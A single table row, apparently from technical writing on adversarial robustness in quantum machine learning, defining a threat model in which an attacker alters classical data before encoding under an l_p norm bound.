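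| The attacker changes classical data before encoding | l_p norm on the data | Describes what the attacker controls, and allows comparison across encodings |
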